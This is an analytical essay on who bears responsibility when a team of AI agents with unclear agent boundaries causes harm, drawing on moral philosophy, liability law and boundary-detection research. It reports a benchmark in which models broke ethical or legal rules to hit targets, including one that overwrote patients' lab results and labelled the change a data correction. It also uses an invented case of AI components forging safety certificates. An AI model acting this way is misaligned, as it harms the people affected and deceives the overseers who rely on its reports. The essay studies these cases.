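# Assigning responsibility in AI organizations whose division into agents is unsettled

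## What an AI organization is and what it means to hold one responsible

An AI organization is a group of AI agents that take on different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term this way for teams of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, and excludes systems whose members compete. In one of the paper's set-ups, a research director oversees specialists and a web-search intern, all of them language models that exchange emails, and a communication director writes the final business proposal. In another, a project manager splits a software job into tickets and hands them to coders, who approve each other's work. Companies already use teams like these in research, software engineering, data analysis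 and customer service.

When an AI organization causes damage, someone has to explain it, put it right and perhaps pay for it. After an accident in a human firm, investigators may argue for years about who did wrong, but they can usually agree on who the people are. In an AI organization, it may be unclear even how many agents there are. The same running software may look like one agent, three agents, or two with the boundary between them in either of two places, and a formal method for finding the boundary may return more than one answer. Assigning responsibility is then a problem for moral philosophy and company law as much as for computer science, and it depends on a few terms that these fields use in different ways.

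### Components, agents and divisions

Shen and colleagues use "agent" for a single language model given a role by a prompt. This suits an experiment, but it settles by definition what counts as one agent, which is otherwise open to dispute. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether there is now one agent or eighteen. A more neutral word is *component*, meaning the smallest unit that an analysis treats as given, such as one running copy of a model together with its instructions. Calling something a component leaves open whether it is an agent, part of one, or neither.

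List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a workable philosophical definition of an agent. An agent has states that represent how the world is, states that encode goals, and a capacity to act on those beliefs in pursuit of those goals. Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and walks there meets all three conditions. On List's account, some animals and robots also meet them, as do firms and states. The definition does not tie an agent to one body or one computer process, so a single agent may consist of several components.

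List's argument for group agents covers only collectives whose behaviour we can't make sense of without treating the whole as an agent, so a team isn't necessarily an agent. Workers on strike, for example, cooperate, but List locates the agency in each worker.

A *division* sorts an organization's components into agents. It is a *partition* when no component belongs to two agents. Three components A, B and C allow five partitions: all separate, all together, or two together and one alone ({A,B},{C}; {A,C},{B}; or {A},{B,C}). Ten components allow 115,975 partitions. A division is not a partition if any of its agents *overlap* (share a component) or are *nested* (one lies wholly inside another).

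*Boundary detection* is the use of a formal procedure to find the right division. The procedure takes data about a system, or a causal model of it, and returns the agents in it, for instance by scoring candidate divisions and keeping the best. It is less clear what the score should measure. Arbel and colleagues want clusters of AI entities that behave as if they pursued one coherent set of goals. They call picking out such lasting units thick identity, as opposed to thin identity, which only ties an AI's action to a human principal. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), compare a view on which an AI mind begins and ends with one running instance of a model with a view on which one mind spans all the instances that show the same character. The first view has the awkward implication that a mind vanishes when its instance ends, even though the machinery behind it persists. The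 lack of any psychological connection between instances counts against the second view. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six coherent framings of an AI "self", including the weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training), the single instance, a collective, and a model together with its surrounding software.

These philosophical and legal proposals give the designer of a detector quite different things to measure, but none of them is a ready-made detector. An organization's division into agents is *unsettled*, or underdetermined, when the evidence and the chosen procedure do not single out one division. The simplest case is a *tie*, in which two divisions score equally well.

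### Causes, blame, explanations and remedies

"Responsible" has several meanings, and it is easy to switch between them when arguing about AI. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them, building on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* is being a cause of an outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. Storms, faulty valves and very young children can all pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses the example of very young children to show that causing a harm is different from being morally responsible for it. The same entry describes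 a man who flips a switch and causes an explosion he had no reason to expect, and who may well not be to blame for it.

*Blameworthiness* means deserving blame. According to Porter and colleagues, an actor deserves blame only if it caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen not to, could reasonably have foreseen what would happen, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

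*Accountability* here means owing an explanation and a correction, though usage varies a good deal. Porter and colleagues use the word for deserving resentment and sanction, which is blameworthiness. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* comes closer to the sense meant here. It separates culpability, which concerns blame and legal liability, from accountability, which concerns tracing and explaining what happened when people deal with a complex AI system.

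A party is *liable* when it owes a legal remedy, most often compensation. A claimant who sues for negligence in a common law country must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Under other rules that require less, an employer can be vicariously liable for what an employee did, and a producer can be strictly liable for a defective product. A party can therefore be liable without having done anything wrong, and wrongdoers can also escape liability. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes cases in which no actor is liable and others in which the nearest human operator is liable though the fault lay elsewhere.

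Of these four, only blameworthiness requires an agent that can understand reasons and respond to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general capacity to evaluate reasons for acting as an example of what might qualify a being as a moral agent. Causation does not require this capacity. Civil liability requires a party that courts treat as a legal person, which companies are and AI systems currently are not. Criminal liability is a partial exception, because most crimes include a mental element such as intention or recklessness. Accountability requires someone who can give the explanation and make the correction, and a company can do both on behalf of a component that understands nothing.

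The twentieth-century philosophers Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart set a lower bar for blame. They held that to call someone responsible is to say that reward or punishment would change that person's conduct. On this view, an AI system that adjusts to incentives might qualify, and Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents do adjust, whatever their inner life. The usual objection, which is strong, is that if blame is only a way to change conduct, it may sometimes be useful to blame the innocent. Incentives are a good reason to make someone pay, but they don't adequately explain who deserves blame.

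Whether an AI system can understand and respond to reasons is disputed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) finds two broad camps, one that thinks a sufficiently complex system could in principle be a moral agent and one that thinks current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sides with the sceptics, arguing that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the agent and a capacity to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer with a wrong reading has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, since the reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks the same applies to language models, because they compute probabilities for the next piece of text and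 draw from them, and a random draw is not a choice. In Keshet's view, this is also true of models that write out their reasoning first, because the reasoning is more text from the same process. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that a model must track its users' reasons to cope with demanding conversations, and that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons might respond to its own. The system doesn't have to be perfectly rational, since weak responsiveness is enough.

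Neither argument seems decisive. A description of how a model picks its next word does not by itself show what the whole system can or cannot do, just as a description of firing neurons leaves out a person's reasons. But keeping track of what a user wants falls well short of treating a reason as a ground for one's own conduct. Some relevant evidence comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models on tasks where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Eleven of the models broke the rules in some runs. When the researchers later asked these eleven to judge their own conduct, seven rated at least 82% of their violations as unethical. A person who knows an act is wrong and does it anyway is more to blame, but Keshet denies that the models' verdicts amount to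 knowing anything.

List holds that an agent with beliefs and goals is not necessarily a moral agent, but he tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, could become moral agents under certain conditions. He is motivated partly by the *responsibility gap*, which arises when someone should answer for a harm but no individual can fairly be held responsible. In his view, people are responsible for what an AI system does to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. But they may all have been careful, and their shares of responsibility may add up to less than a human being would bear for the same act.

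### Two forged certificates

The following case is invented. Company North runs A, a component that approves purchases. Company South supplies B and C, two copies of one model, which vet suppliers. B and C each forge a safety certificate for a part. A approves the purchase without checking. The part is defective and causes €800,000 of damage. The damage would not have happened without A's approval and at least one forged certificate, but either certificate would have been enough.

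This example is plausible. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial and found only 30. It overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database and described the change as a data quality correction. Across the 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero to 62.8%. All these tests involved single agents, so they don't show how often two copies would both forge the same kind of document. A's lapse has a precedent in Shen and colleagues' software teams, where reviewers tended to approve tickets without checking for conflicts with their own work.

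The causal facts about the components are simple. A's approval and B's certificate were together sufficient for the damage, and so were A's approval and C's certificate. Each component is a necessary element of at least one of these sets, so all three were causes by the NESS test. By a cruder test, on which a component is a cause only if the damage would not have happened without it, only A was a cause, because either certificate was enough without the other.

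Components A, B and C can be grouped into agents in more than one way. B writes to A's memory, so a detector that looks for shared memory puts A and B together and leaves C on its own. Call {A,B},{C} the *memory division*. B and C have the same weights and instructions, so a detector that looks for shared goals puts those two together and leaves A on its own. Call {A},{B,C} the *model division*. Suppose the investigators' procedure uses both signals and the two divisions tie. More logs would not break the tie, because everyone already agrees on what each component did.

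If we divide the components into agents by memory, one agent forged a certificate and then relied on it to approve a purchase, while another forged a certificate that made no difference to the outcome. If we divide them by model, one agent forged both certificates, and another, which forged nothing, failed to check them. The division by model happens to match the division between the two companies, whereas the division by memory produces an agent with one component from North and one from South.

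The bill is €800,000 under either division into agents. Is the responsible party North, South, both, or one of the agents, and if it is an agent, which one?

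## Why boundary detection can return several answers

The memory division and the model division tie because the investigators' procedure uses two signals that support different groupings. The procedure is invented, but real ones have a similar problem. Researchers have proposed such procedures in biology, the science of consciousness, AI safety and the theory of cellular automata, but they disagree about what makes something one individual. Their criteria include whether it carries information forward in time, whether it can be cut in two without loss, whether it adapts to the consequences of its actions, and whether a disturbance in one part reaches the rest.

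### Units that carry their past into their future

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) aims to find individuals in measurements of living systems without assuming that individuals are cells, organisms or colonies. It starts from the idea that an individual carries information from its past into its future, while an arbitrary collection of parts does not.

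They measure this with mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Pick some of the measured variables as the candidate system S and treat everything else as its environment E. Together, S and E provide a certain amount of information about S′, the system's next state. That amount splits in two ways, where the upright bar means "for someone who already knows":

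I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)

I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

In the top line, the system gets credit for everything its own past predicts, and the environment gets credit for the rest. Krakauer and colleagues call the system's share, I(S; S′), its autonomy. If the environment's share is zero, the system is informationally closed, because the environment adds no predictive information beyond the system's own state. In the bottom line, the environment gets credit first and the system gets the rest.

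The two lines can give opposite results for the same data. Suppose B is the system and C is the environment. Each stores one yes-or-no setting that varies from job to job but stays fixed during a job, and the two settings always match because the components are copies. The top line then attributes one bit to B and none to C, while the bottom line does the reverse. Krakauer and colleagues mention that a finer decomposition would remove the ambiguity by separating what the system and the environment share from what each contributes alone.

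To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues add variables to the system and check whether autonomy rises. If it doesn't, the new variable belongs to the environment. But autonomy can only rise or stay level as a system grows. Three unrelated components that each remember one bit have an autonomy of one bit each, two bits for any pair and three bits for all three, so autonomy alone would favour grouping them together. Krakauer and colleagues therefore also look at how much the system depends on its environment. There are good grounds for expanding the boundary when autonomy rises and dependence falls. In the example, dependence is already zero and cannot fall, so there is no such case for merging the components. In messier systems, a new variable may bring outside influences of its own, and then autonomy and dependence can both rise, leaving conflicting evidence about where the boundary lies.

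Even when boundary detection works, it can find individuals nested inside other individuals instead of a single list of separate ones. Krakauer and colleagues intended this, since organelles sit inside cells and cells inside bodies, and they think each may be an individual to some degree. An AI organization could be nested in the same way if each component kept a stable memory and the whole team kept a stable plan. The answer also depends on the time scale of the measurements, because the regularities may not show up over very short or very long intervals. For example, a team might look like one unit when measured from day to day, but like a collection of separate individuals when measured from second to second.

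### Ruling out overlap

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, does not allow conscious systems to nest or overlap. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that every experience is definite, containing what it contains and no more, so its physical basis must be a definite set of units. If two candidate sets share a unit, at most one of them can be the physical basis of an experience.

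The calculation needs a causal model that gives the probability of each next state after someone sets the units to any chosen state. The analyst picks a candidate set of units and holds everything outside it fixed. The analyst then divides the set into parts, replaces the connections between them with random noise, and measures how much this reduces the set's causal power over its own past and future states. The analyst compares the possible divisions to find the one with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss possible for a division of that shape. The absolute loss from that division is the set's integrated information, or φ. After scoring all the candidates, the analyst keeps the set with the highest φ, discards every set that overlaps with it, and repeats the search among the remaining units. In one example with three units, a pair has a φ of 0.17, the trio 0.13 and one member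 of the pair by itself 0.06, so the analyst keeps the pair.

When two overlapping sets tie for first place, Albantakis and colleagues pass over both and choose the next best set that is unique. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) explain in *System Integrated Information* that neither of the tied sets is definite, so they exclude each other. If {A,B} and {B,C} tied in the case of the forged certificates, the procedure would drop both and might then select all three components together or one component alone. Either result would be a single answer, but with a lower score than the two dropped sets. This makes sense if the aim is to find something that must have exact borders in order to exist. An investigator who wants to know who should answer for €800,000 has no comparable reason to prefer the lower-scoring set.

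Version 3.0 of the theory also had another kind of tie, which arises in calculating Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness. The calculation has six nested steps, each of which finds a maximum or a minimum. One step finds, for each group of units, the part of the system on which that group has its most irreducible cause or effect. Several parts often tie, but each gives the later steps a different probability distribution. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, show that the value of Φ depends on which part the analyst chooses. The standard software takes the largest of the tied parts and, if they are the same size, the first on its list.

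Hanson and Walker wrote a version of the software that follows every branch. For a system of two connected logic gates, an AND and an OR, it found 83 values of Φ that all satisfy the definition. For a three-part model of the cell cycle in yeast, it found 244, ranging from 0 to 0.83 bits. Earlier researchers had published only one of these, 0.09. Of the small published systems that Hanson and Walker checked, only a model of a photodiode had a single value. The values for both the gates and the yeast model included zero and positive numbers, so the theory did not determine whether either system was an integrated whole.

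They also review four proposed repairs. Choosing the largest tied part, or the smallest, fails when the tied parts are the same size. Adding up the tied values gives a single number but loses the shape of the distributions, which the theory needs to describe what an experience is like. Discarding all the tied parts also gives a single number, but that number is zero for the two connected gates, even though they plainly combine information.

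These results don't carry over to the boundary search in version 4.0, which uses a different score. Marshall and colleagues point out that the boundary can be found without breaking ties between states or cuts that give the same φ. Size is a more practical obstacle. The published examples are tiny simulated networks, whereas an organization with ten components has 1,023 candidate sets, and for each the analyst would have to know how language models respond in every possible state.

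### Agents as systems that would adapt

Unlike these two procedures, the one in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks for goals. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

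"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse that can go left or right on ice. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The model contains two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese on one occasion. Mechanism variables record the rules behind these events, such as how slippery the ice is, how often the cheese is on the right, and how the mouse chooses. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, in a way the mouse can learn about, and observes whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes in response.

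Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice, so position was only a means to the cheese. The mouse still responds to changes in the supply of cheese, unless its choices no longer affect anything. The algorithm therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal. It assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method correctly identifies decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and that experimenters can make any necessary change in a way that the agents notice.

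One of the five assumptions directly affects how many agents are counted. Kenton and colleagues assume that two unrelated sets of decisions were made by two agents, though they concede that no experiment could show whether there were two or only one. This is convenient for drawing diagrams, but it fixes in advance something investigators may want to find out, such as whether one assistant that does two unrelated jobs is one agent.

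The number of agents the method finds also depends on how detailed the diagram is. In a common machine-learning design, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's goal is an accurate one, so the method finds two agents. If the modeller leaves out the critic's variables, the method finds only one. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate descriptions of the same system.

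The boundary can also extend back in time. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so on this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of a program that learned a task and then stopped learning. In the case of the forged certificates, this could put Company South's engineers inside the same agent as B and C, though no one would infer that from the purchase logs.

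*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), objects that a person has to label by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the verdict is only yes or no. The labels are not obvious for language models. A modeller could defend treating B's written instructions either as part of the rule by which B decides or as something B reads before deciding. The choice affects whether B counts as having adapted when someone rewrites the instructions after a change in circumstances.

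MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score for how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. But they acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the analyst considers. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as doing what it does, so scoring a language model on its own text would tell us little. If the analyst overlooks the variable that the system really pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. The analyst must also propose a set of decisions before scoring it, so the method does not find the boundaries itself.

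### Boundaries that last over a range of thresholds

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) considers how to tell exact copies apart, which matters for AI organizations because they often run many copies of one model. Comparing the copies' contents cannot distinguish them, since the contents are identical. Altering one copy can, because its own future changes and the other copy's future may not.

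The paper works with cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by one fixed rule, and follows a region of the grid from step to step. It measures the change in each step as the number of bits a program would need to reconstruct the old contents from the new or the new from the old, whichever is greater. Two regions are linked at threshold k if they are joined by a chain of steps in which no step's change exceeds k. A region's contents can therefore change completely over many small steps.

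The links alone aren't enough, because a chain that a short program can specify may run through empty space. Doubrovinski adds tests that replace the contents of a region and let the system run on. The region passes its disturbances to a later one if a short program can locate the later region and if, for at least three quarters of the possible replacements, the replacement can be recovered from the later region's contents to within k bits. The two regions are separated if, for at least three quarters of the possible replacements, the later region's contents carry at most k bits about the replacement. Individuals are histories between which disturbances pass.

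As the threshold k varies, individuals appear, split and merge. Doubrovinski grades each split by the range of thresholds over which it persists, rather than picking one value of k as correct. One theorem concerns the parity rule, under which a square pattern produces copies of itself. A square with sides of q cells splits into four separated individuals by step q, and the split persists over a range of thresholds on the order of q². A split in a large pattern is therefore much more robust than one in a small pattern. Whether persistence is a good reason to hold a unit responsible is a separate question.

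This seems a more candid way to report an unsettled boundary than giving only the top result at one setting, but it leaves the investigator with a graded set of divisions. Doubrovinski also builds a nested structure from all the regions at once, so individuals may again lie inside individuals. The method is far from practical use on language models. It applies to deterministic systems, while the output of language models is usually partly random, and no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a given task.

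Doubrovinski proves more generally that two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. Even a perfect record of what an organization did may therefore not be enough to identify its agents, and someone may have to rerun the organization with one component altered and see what else changes.

### Ten language models guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such measures to groups of language models to test whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. Ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know how many others there were or what they had guessed. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings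 back and forth past the target, so they do better if some adjust and others keep their numbers the same.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules of the game. In the persona condition, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third condition, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

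The main test for group-level structure measures how much information the group's current error provides about its error in the next round, then subtracts the information that each agent's guess provides about that same error. A positive result means that the group's total predicts its own future better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions does. A second test checks pairs of agents for information about their joint future that neither agent provides alone. Riedl compared the scores with scores from shuffled data to see what would appear without real coordination. Some of the shuffled data had the agents' identities mixed up, and some had their guesses shifted in time.

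On both tests, the typical score was above the shuffled baseline in all three conditions, but this evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the main test at the usual 5% level, no more than expected by chance. This matters for anyone who hopes to use the test after an accident, when there is only one organization to examine.

Agents with personas took on more distinct and stable roles than agents in the plain condition, and agents with both personas and the instruction to think about others did so even more. Riedl also measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error. The result was close to zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive in the condition with both personas and the instruction, which Riedl interprets as a change from a loose collection to an integrated group. But the evidence on the main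 test was weakest in that same condition (p = 0.02). The main test subtracts the parts, which penalises groups whose members carry overlapping information, so a well-aligned group can score badly. An investigator's choice among Riedl's tests could therefore affect which groups appear integrated.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Groups did better when their members' contributions both overlapped and complemented each other, but neither quality alone predicted success. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. Riedl acknowledges that all of these results come from a single simple game.

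The experiment took its ten agents as given and tested whether they formed a larger whole, so it did not test how to identify the agents themselves. It still suggests that a boundary can depend on something as small as an instruction in the prompt. Adding one changed how far the group behaved as a unit, even though the model and the task stayed the same.

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas reviewed the experiment in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Riedl is an author of both papers, so the review is more a restatement than an independent check. Riedl and Rosas are frank about how much the analyst has to decide. Their method divides the information that two sources carry about a target into a part the sources share, a part unique to each, and a part available only from both together, which they call synergy. Krakauer and colleagues had hoped for this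 kind of finer decomposition. But standard information theory supplies only three equations for these four unknowns, so someone has to add a definition before they can be solved.

The amount of synergy found can depend on how shared information is defined. Suppose that B has the answer to one yes-or-no question, C has the answer to an unrelated one, and the target is the pair of answers. Each provides one bit, and together they provide two. Intuitively, each contributes one unique bit and there is no synergy. One common definition, however, sets the shared part equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. It therefore counts one bit as shared, none as unique and one as synergy, even though B and C have no information in common. Riedl used this as one of two definitions, but the comparison with time-shifted data offers some protection, because a spurious bit of this kind would also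 appear in the baseline.

Riedl and Rosas report that some of the properties people want from a definition are incompatible, and that no definition is best in every setting. They also note that the theory doesn't specify the parts, the target or the time scale. They recommend choosing these on theoretical grounds and checking whether the result holds under other choices, as Riedl did with three targets.

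### Three sources of ambiguity

A procedure may return several answers because there is too little data. Riedl's games were short, and estimates of information tend to be too high when there are few rounds, so the tests looked at pairs and triplets of agents rather than all ten together. In the forged certificates case, investigators might not know whether C could also read A's memory. Better logs, longer observation and, where Doubrovinski's result applies, experiments on a rerun of the system all help, and enough evidence removes this kind of ambiguity.

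The tie between the memory division and the model division comes from the choice of measure or variables. Giving the two signals different weights would break the tie, but someone would have to justify the weights on grounds not found in the logs. Choosing whether to draw the critic separately from the actor, or which definition of shared information to use, requires the same kind of justification.

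Nobody designed these measures to find who is fit to be blamed. Krakauer and colleagues were looking for biological individuals, Albantakis and colleagues for the physical basis of experience, and Doubrovinski for persistent patterns on a grid. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition or consciousness into the group-level results. Kenton and colleagues come closest, since they describe an agent's outputs as moved by reasons, but they test whether behaviour changes when its consequences change. The mouse passes this test, though nobody thinks a mouse can weigh moral reasons. A high score on any of these measures may be relevant to blame, but showing how would take a further argument.

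Finally, the system itself may be symmetrical or nested. Suppose, contrary to the original case, that C wrote to A's memory exactly as B does. Swapping B and C would then turn {A,B},{C} into {A,C},{B} without changing any fact about the organization's structure. A procedure that relies only on those facts could not score one of these divisions above the other. It could return both, or it could fall back on one of the three partitions that the swap leaves unchanged: all separate, all together, or {A},{B,C}. Collecting more logs would not settle the choice, because the symmetry would remain. Nesting is less troubling in theory, because the answers are compatible. A team and the larger organization around it may both pass the same test for an individual, as a cell and a body do, and a procedure that reported only one of them would be incomplete.

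## The problem of many hands when the number of agents is unsettled

Blame was hard to assign in large organizations long before anyone doubted how many agents they contained. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to tell who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging officials one by one, according to what each caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together.

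The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, restate her four barriers to accountability: many hands, the excuse that software always has bugs, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and an industry that owns its software without being liable for it. An AI organization faces one of these barriers whether or not its components can be moral actors. If A, B and C can be moral actors, blame can get lost among more hands, and if they can't, blaming them makes them scapegoats for the people responsible.

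Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart gave a more exact definition in their 2015 book. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes it, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any of the individuals responsible. In a looser version from 2012, the problem was a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic, depending on why we are distributing responsibility. Thompson described a difficulty in finding the responsible people, but under the 2015 definition there may be none. TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a course page for engineering students, gives an example. Four people each play a part in bringing a new material into use. It turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and a cleaner dies. Their actions together led to the death, but none of the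 four seems responsible for it.

### How every condition can fail at once

The 2015 book uses five factors to judge whether an individual is responsible. They include knowledge, causality, freedom to act and wrongdoing, according to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, which interviewed van de Poel. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use only three conditions: the person chose autonomously, acted in a way that was a causal factor in the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They leave out knowledge only because, to keep the model simple, they assume everyone knows what each combination of actions would lead to.

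An invented case in Miller's *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (2021) shows how a large organization can put all these conditions in doubt. Three engineers at a car company review a cheaper ignition switch. One considers it unsafe, one thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and submit a single report, which the senior engineer writes. A design executive presents the report to the board, which must defer to the executive on safety and votes 9–1 for the switch. The board later triples production. Doubts spread among the staff but never reach the board, and six drivers die.

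No board member alone could have changed a 9–1 vote, so each of the nine can deny having made a difference. The board had not seen the test data, and the engineers did not know how many cars the company would build. Company policy left the board little freedom to question the executive. Everyone followed the rules, and even the engineer who was mistaken gave an honest opinion. Yet it seems odd to say that nobody did anything wrong when the company sold a dangerous switch despite warnings from its own staff.

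### The list of individuals

We need to know who the individuals are before we can say that none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees make this requirement explicit, because they represent a situation as a game, and a game begins with a finite set of players. They show why the choice of players matters with a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Someone promises to water a friend's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. The Queen of England didn't water it either, so a theory that counts the first omission as a cause may have to count hers as well. Braham and van Hees avoid this by leaving the Queen out of the game, and they concede that specifying the game is "not an innocuous choice".

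In that puzzle, we at least know that the Queen is one person. The 2015 book sets aside metaphysical questions about collectives, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, and it can do so because the members of a human organization are people on any theory. In an AI organization, the same components may count as an individual or as a collective. If we count B and C as one agent rather than as a collective of two, a harm for which only the collective was responsible becomes a harm for which an individual is responsible, although nothing in the organization has changed.

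For the sake of argument, we can assume that a component or a set of components can be a moral agent. If A, B and C are three agents in the forged certificates case, B can say that C's certificate would have been enough without B's, and C can say the same of B's certificate. A can say that it did not know about either forgery. The organization as a whole forged certificates and relied on them to buy a defective part, yet each member has an excuse. This looks like the kind of gap that van de Poel and colleagues define.

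Under the model division, {B,C} made both certificates, so it can't excuse one by pointing to the other, just as someone who fires two fatal bullets can't plead that either one would have killed the victim anyway. Without {B,C} there would have been no certificate and no damage, and {B,C} knew about the forgeries because it made them. The memory division closes the gap differently. {A,B} gave the approval, without which there would have been no damage, and it can hardly plead ignorance of a forgery it produced.

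| How we count the agents | Agents without which there would have been no damage | Did any of these agents know of a forgery? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | A | No |
| Memory division: {A,B},{C} | {A,B} | Yes, it forged one certificate |
| Model division: {A},{B,C} | A and {B,C} | Yes, {B,C} forged both |

The gap seems to exist when we count three agents and to close under either of the tied divisions, but the first row of the table relies on a poor test of causation. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) discusses the plea "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is common in organizations because their members are often interchangeable. If we accept it from one member, we may have to accept it from all of them, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.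 The forgeries by B and C both pass this test and the NESS test.

*Being implicated* describes a case that supports Thompson's view. An earthquake traps a man under a beam, and three passersby, unaware of one another, hear his cries and walk on. Moving the beam would have taken two of them, so none of them could have saved him alone. We would still be indignant with each of them over his death. As with B and C, none of the three can use the others' conduct as an excuse.

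A's excuse is not much better. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials can be responsible without having foreseen a particular subordinate's act, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested sometimes broke rules to meet a target, so whoever put A in charge of approvals had reason to expect forgeries, even if A did not.

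With a better test of causation, the forged certificates leave no gap in responsibility under any of the three ways of counting. B and C each knowingly did something wrong that helped cause the damage. Counting them as one agent may even weaken the case for blame. Two copies of one model may both forge certificates because they share a flaw from their training or instructions. If B could not affect what C did, no single choice by {B,C} could have prevented both forgeries. The people who trained or instructed the model may have been the only ones who could have prevented both with one decision.

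The remaining blame is scattered. B and C answer for their forgeries, A perhaps answers for approving without a check, and nobody answers for the whole. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a hiring committee must choose between two theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in Ben's favour. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a theorist but not of a man, and the reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie.

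Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of decision procedures, a procedure without a dictator can avoid gaps only by allowing fragmentation. They define a dictator as an agent that can force any possible outcome. In the case of the certificates, whether there is a dictator depends on the division. Under the memory division, {A,B} is a dictator because it can cause the damage by forging and approving, or prevent it by refusing to approve, whatever C does. Under the model division, there is no dictator because A and {B,C} can each prevent the damage, but neither can cause it alone.

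### Shared memory and knowledge

A responsibility gap that depends on the division into agents is easier to find when no component does anything wrong by itself. In a version of the case without forgery, B learns from the supplier that the part weakens above 60°C and saves this figure in A's memory. A knows that the part will run at 80°C, but nobody has told either component to compare the two figures. A approves the purchase without opening B's entry, and the part fails.

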